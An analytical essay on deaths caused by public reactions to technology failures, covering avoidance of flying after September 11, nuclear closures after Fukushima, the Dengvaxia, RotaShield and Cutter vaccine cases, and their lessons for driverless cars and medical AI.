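Finally, all three companies had small fleets, so nobody has yet seen how the public would respond to the number of deaths a large fleet would cause. Waymo's cars each drive roughly 50,000 miles a year. A million such cars would drive 50 billion miles, over which human drivers would kill about 500 people. If the cars were 80 per cent safer, about 100 people would still die in crashes with them every year, or two a week.

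## Deaths caused by public reactions in vaccination, nuclear power and air travel

Driverless fleets are still so small that taking them off the road would directly cause few deaths. Vaccines, nuclear power stations and airliners affect far more people, and researchers have estimated how many died after governments or the public cut back on using them. In some cases, the reaction seems to have caused more deaths than the original failure.

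The psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of Risk* (1987) why the size of the public reaction to an accident often has little to do with the number of victims. People treat an accident as a signal of what may happen next. A train crash can kill many people but cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because trains are familiar. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning of something worse.

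Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues (1988) developed this idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They argued that scientists, journalists, officials and neighbours can make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it, and that the effects then spread from the victims to the company involved, the rest of its industry and sometimes other technologies. The theory helps explain why reactions grow, but estimating how many deaths they cause or prevent takes separate evidence.

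### Driving after September 11, 2001

The terrorist attacks of September 11 killed about 3,000 people, and many Americans then avoided flying. Air travel was 20 per cent lower that October than a year earlier, and still 12 per cent lower in December. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that 1,595 people died on the roads in the 12 months after the attacks because they avoided flying, about six times the 256 passengers he counted on the hijacked planes.

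Gigerenzer compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for 1996 to 2000. He raised that average by nine crashes a month because the 2001 figures had been slightly higher even before the attacks. In the year after the attacks, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline, averaging 1.06 deaths each. Consistent with his explanation, driving increased most on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips, and both traffic and fatal crashes returned to normal after a year.

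But extra driving probably explains only about half of these deaths. Americans drove about 2.8 trillion miles a year, and after the attacks their mileage grew about two percentage points faster than before. At the usual rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, the extra 56 billion miles would have caused about 850 deaths. Deaths per mile also rose in late 2001, perhaps because people under stress drove less carefully.

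Estimates also vary with the baseline. Gigerenzer's first paper (2004) estimated 353 extra deaths from October to December 2001. Projecting the trend from earlier in 2001 gives 1,018 for the same three months. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon controlled for weather, road conditions and longer trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month, or about 980 over three months. They thought the total might be as high as 2,300.

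A critique of Gigerenzer's 2004 paper, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the possibility that he committed the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Some may also have driven because new security checks made flying less convenient, rather than out of fear. This second doubt matters less to a utilitarian, because deaths that result from security checks are also effects of the reaction to the attacks.

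Other attacks had different results. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests that this was because Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport than the United States. In the United States, driving increased most in states with a lot of highway per inhabitant, which supports the idea that people drove more where driving was easy. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that after the London bombings of 2005, people travelled less on the underground and bicycle accidents increased.

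The cost of avoiding a technology therefore depends on what people do instead. If M is the amount of use they give up, s the number of deaths per unit of the substitute and t the number per unit of the technology, then

R = M(s − t)

R is positive if the substitute is more dangerous, and negative if people switch to something safer or stay at home unharmed. The formula leaves out effects on how fast the technology improves and on whether people trust other technologies.

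### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, but many people, most of them old, died because of the evacuation. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, which had supplied about 30 per cent of its electricity.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of higher electricity prices after power companies burned more expensive fuels. Prices rose by different amounts in different regions, so they could compare how price increases affected deaths in cold weather. They estimated that higher prices led people to use less heating, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they cited for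 the evacuation. Their data covered 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, there were about 4,600 extra deaths nationwide.

He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimated a much higher figure for the government's campaigns to save electricity. Officials set regional savings targets of up to 15 per cent and asked households to use fans or set their air conditioners to 28°C. He and Tanaka found that extreme temperatures killed more people in regions with higher targets, especially in summer, and estimated that the campaigns could have led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. Over four years that would be about 31,000, nearly seven times the scaled-up estimate for prices.

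The two estimates partly conflict, because Neidell and colleagues found that higher prices increased deaths in winter but not in summer. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka reply that prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use, so a study of prices would miss most of the effect. The main weakness of their own estimate is that regions with high targets may have differed in other ways after the disaster. The targets depended largely on how much each region had relied on nuclear power, which they treat as unrelated to people's health. If they are right, closing the reactors was only part of the problem, because the government could have kept its targets for offices and factories while telling old people to leave their air conditioning on.

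Germany had 17 reactors in 2011 and took eight of them out of service soon after the Fukushima accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the closures up to 2017 led to more than 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. They used machine learning to predict how much electricity each German power plant would have produced, hour by hour, with and without the phase-out, then combined each plant's emissions with published estimates of the harm those emissions do. The phase-out reduced nuclear production by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced just over half of this, and gas and imports about a third. In the formula, M is 53 terawatt-hours and s − t is about 21 deaths per terawatt-hour.

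Jarvis and colleagues also tried a second method, which used readings from pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres. It put the damage at about half as much, equivalent to roughly 540 deaths a year at the value they put on a life. They preferred the first method, but in the published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), they reduced their estimate of the total cost to society from about $12 billion a year to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

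It is unclear how much of Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors was a reaction to Fukushima. An earlier German government had planned to close every reactor by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures not long before the accident. If a later government would have restored the old plan, Fukushima only brought some closures forward.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the campaign group WePlanet, puts the total at about 24,000 deaths by March 2026. This figure includes later closures, but it is probably too high because the report assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost output until 2023, a far larger share than Jarvis and colleagues found.

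The closures could also have saved lives by reducing the risk of a nuclear accident. If a serious accident would kill 10,000 people, the closures would have to prevent one about every nine years to avert as many deaths as the pollution caused, or one every 18 years on the lower estimate of pollution deaths. Such frequent accidents are hard to believe, because the country's reactors had run for half a century without a comparable disaster.

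Yet 81 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, points out that a nuclear accident is easy to notice, whereas a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. The people killed by the pollution were still statistical lives after they died, because nobody could identify them individually.

### Two vaccines

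In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease, and the government suspended the programme. By then over 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. Researchers thought that 80 to 85 per cent of children had already been infected, so between 125,000 and 166,000 of those vaccinated may have been at greater risk.

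Dengvaxia resembled a driverless car that harms some people and protects more. In the trial data behind later advice from the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine prevented about 15 hospital admissions for every 1,000 people who had already had dengue, and caused about five for every 1,000 who had not. If 80 per cent of the Filipino children had already been infected, vaccinating 1,000 of them would prevent about 12 admissions and cause one. A blood test could identify most of the people the vaccine put at risk, so doctors could vaccinate only the others.

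When vaccinated children in the Philippines died of dengue, the public and the media widely blamed the vaccine, although it gave only partial protection and some of the children would have caught the disease anyway. Heidi Larson and colleagues (2019) found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent in 2018. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that confidence then partly recovered.

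Measles killed more than 400 people in the Philippines in the first half of 2019. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of parents and other caregivers, attributes outbreaks of measles and polio to the fall in vaccination after the scare. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television, makes a similar claim, but neither study tests it. Measles vaccination had been declining for about a decade, and *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* describes long-standing problems with staffing and supplies. The scare very probably contributed to the outbreak, but it could account for a small part of the deaths or for most of them.

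Distrust of Dengvaxia may also have caused harm later. At a 2025 conference on dengue, the doctor Hoe Nam Leong argued that it had reduced the use of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines and several neighbouring countries, according to *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*. An estimate that counted only the harm from measles would omit this effect.

Withdrawing the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield probably caused more deaths, though mostly in countries that had never used it. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and before vaccines it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries. American regulators approved RotaShield in August 1998. By the following July, doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. *The dichotomy of pathogens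 and allergens in vaccination approaches* gives a final count of 101 confirmed cases and attributes no deaths to the vaccine.

The risk of intussusception was about one case per 10,000 infants. The condition is much more dangerous in poor countries, where many families can't reach a hospital in time. *Intussusception and Other Adverse Event Surveillance after Pilot Introduction of Rotavirus Vaccine* puts the death rate among cases in those countries at up to 10 per cent, and *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*, a study from Burkina Faso, at up to 25 per cent.

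The case for using the vaccine is strong even at the higher figure. Suppose a poor country vaccinates a million infants, and the vaccine causes 100 cases of intussusception, 25 of them fatal. Suppose also that rotavirus would otherwise kill 3,000 of the million, roughly the world average at the time. If the vaccine prevents half of these deaths, it saves 1,500 lives. In the ledger, S is 1,500, K is 25 and the net saving before any reaction is 1,475.

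Two safer vaccines became available in 2006, after very large trials to check for intussusception. In some countries they cause one or two cases per 100,000 infants, so switching to them would prevent about 20 of the 25 deaths in the example. Each year without any vaccine would lead to 1,475 more deaths.

The number of lives lost worldwide is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how quickly poor countries would have adopted RotaShield. Suppose it had reached a tenth of the children who were dying of rotavirus and prevented half of those deaths. With 400,000 deaths a year, it would have saved 20,000 lives annually, or 140,000 in the seven years before the new vaccines. But this may be too optimistic. WHO did not recommend the new vaccines for every country until 2009, and by May 2016 only 81 countries had introduced them nationally, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.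 If RotaShield had spread as slowly, it would have saved few people in its first years, though the delay until the new vaccines could still have led to deaths after 2006.

### The Cutter incident

In April 1955, within two weeks of the United States approving the first polio vaccine, doctors began reporting paralysis in vaccinated children. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, had failed to kill all the virus in some of its batches. The faulty vaccine paralysed about 200 people and killed 10, including some who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

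The government had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn on 27 April and suspended all polio vaccination on 7 May while it inspected the other manufacturers. Vaccination resumed in stages later that month. Manufacturers had to filter the virus more thoroughly and test larger samples, and the government set up a new division to regulate vaccines. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957.

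Most of the decline in polio was due to the vaccine, not the response to the Cutter incident. The response saved lives to the extent that it prevented more faulty batches or persuaded parents to keep vaccinating their children, and there is no good estimate of either effect. But polio killed more than 3,000 Americans in 1952, so abandoning the vaccine could easily have killed far more people than Cutter's mistake did.

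The reaction may also have done harm. The suspension came shortly before summer, when polio spread most, and some people may have caught the disease while waiting for the vaccine. A jury later held Cutter liable for the injuries even though it found the company had not been negligent. The vaccine scientist Paul Offit argues in *The Cutter Incident* (2005) that this kind of liability drove companies out of making vaccines. If so, lives lost because there were fewer vaccines offset some of the lives that better testing saved.

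### Why the results differed

The availability of a safe substitute explains much of the difference between these cases, and also why the Madrid bombings didn't lead to more road deaths. In 1955, parents could soon get another company's version of the polio vaccine. In 1999, there was no other rotavirus vaccine, and in 2001, the main alternative to flying for Americans was driving, which is more dangerous.

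A quick explanation helps if people can use it to tell what is still safe. Investigators traced the first polio cases to Cutter within days, so officials could withdraw that company's vaccine and then check the others. Sanofi also explained the problem with Dengvaxia, but only after hundreds of thousands of children had received it. Many dengue infections cause no symptoms, so few parents could have known whether their child had ever had one, and the explanation gave them a reason to worry about every vaccinated child.

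Trust in the authorities is a less reliable protection than it seems. The Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines in 2015, but lost much of that confidence within three years. Lai and colleagues' model allows for this, since a society with high trust isn't necessarily stable in it. How regulators respond to a failure may matter more than how much people trusted them before it. American officials inspected the manufacturers and changed the tests, whereas the Philippine scare became a political fight.

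Fear of the original danger probably also matters. American parents in 1955 had seen polio paralyse children every summer, so refusing the vaccine also seemed dangerous. Measles was less frightening to Filipinos because earlier vaccination had brought it under control. A technology that works well can therefore make people less afraid of giving it up.

There are too few cases to tell how much each of these factors contributed. In the Cutter incident, a safe substitute, a quick explanation, an active regulator and a frightening disease were all present.

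### How far the cases apply to AI

Driverless cars are most like air travel, since many people who stop using them will drive instead. Suppose that driverless cars covered a tenth of American miles, about 300 billion a year, and had 80 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, whose recent rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If one alarming crash led a quarter of passengers to go back to driving for a year, about 720 more people would die, even without a ban. This is within the range of estimates of extra road deaths in the three months after September 11.

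AI companies can fix their products much faster than vaccine makers. Replacing the rotavirus vaccine took seven years, while a carmaker can send new software to its whole fleet in days. That should make it more common for officials to stop a product briefly and for people to return soon to a better one, as happened with the polio vaccine after the Cutter incident. However, fast fixes don't always work, as Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses showed.

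Officials also need to be able to separate one company's fault from everyone else's. California did this when it suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep operating. In experiments, however, people tend to expect unrelated algorithms to fail in the same way. Separating faults will be harder if many companies build their products on the same AI model, because a fault in the model could affect all of those products, as if every manufacturer's vaccine had been defective and not just a batch from Cutter.

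The comparison is weaker for chatbots because nobody knows what people would do without them. Someone who stops telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might talk to a doctor, a friend or no one. Until researchers know how often each happens, they can't tell whether R is positive or negative.

RotaShield may be the most useful comparison for medical AI. Suppose a program that reads scans makes some fatal mistakes that American radiologists would not, and the United States withdraws it. Withdrawal could be right for American patients, who still have the radiologists. The same program might save many people in a country where most scans go unread, but that country's health ministry may not want to approve a program that American regulators have rejected. A utilitarian in Washington would have to count the deaths in that country too, even though no American voter would blame her for them.
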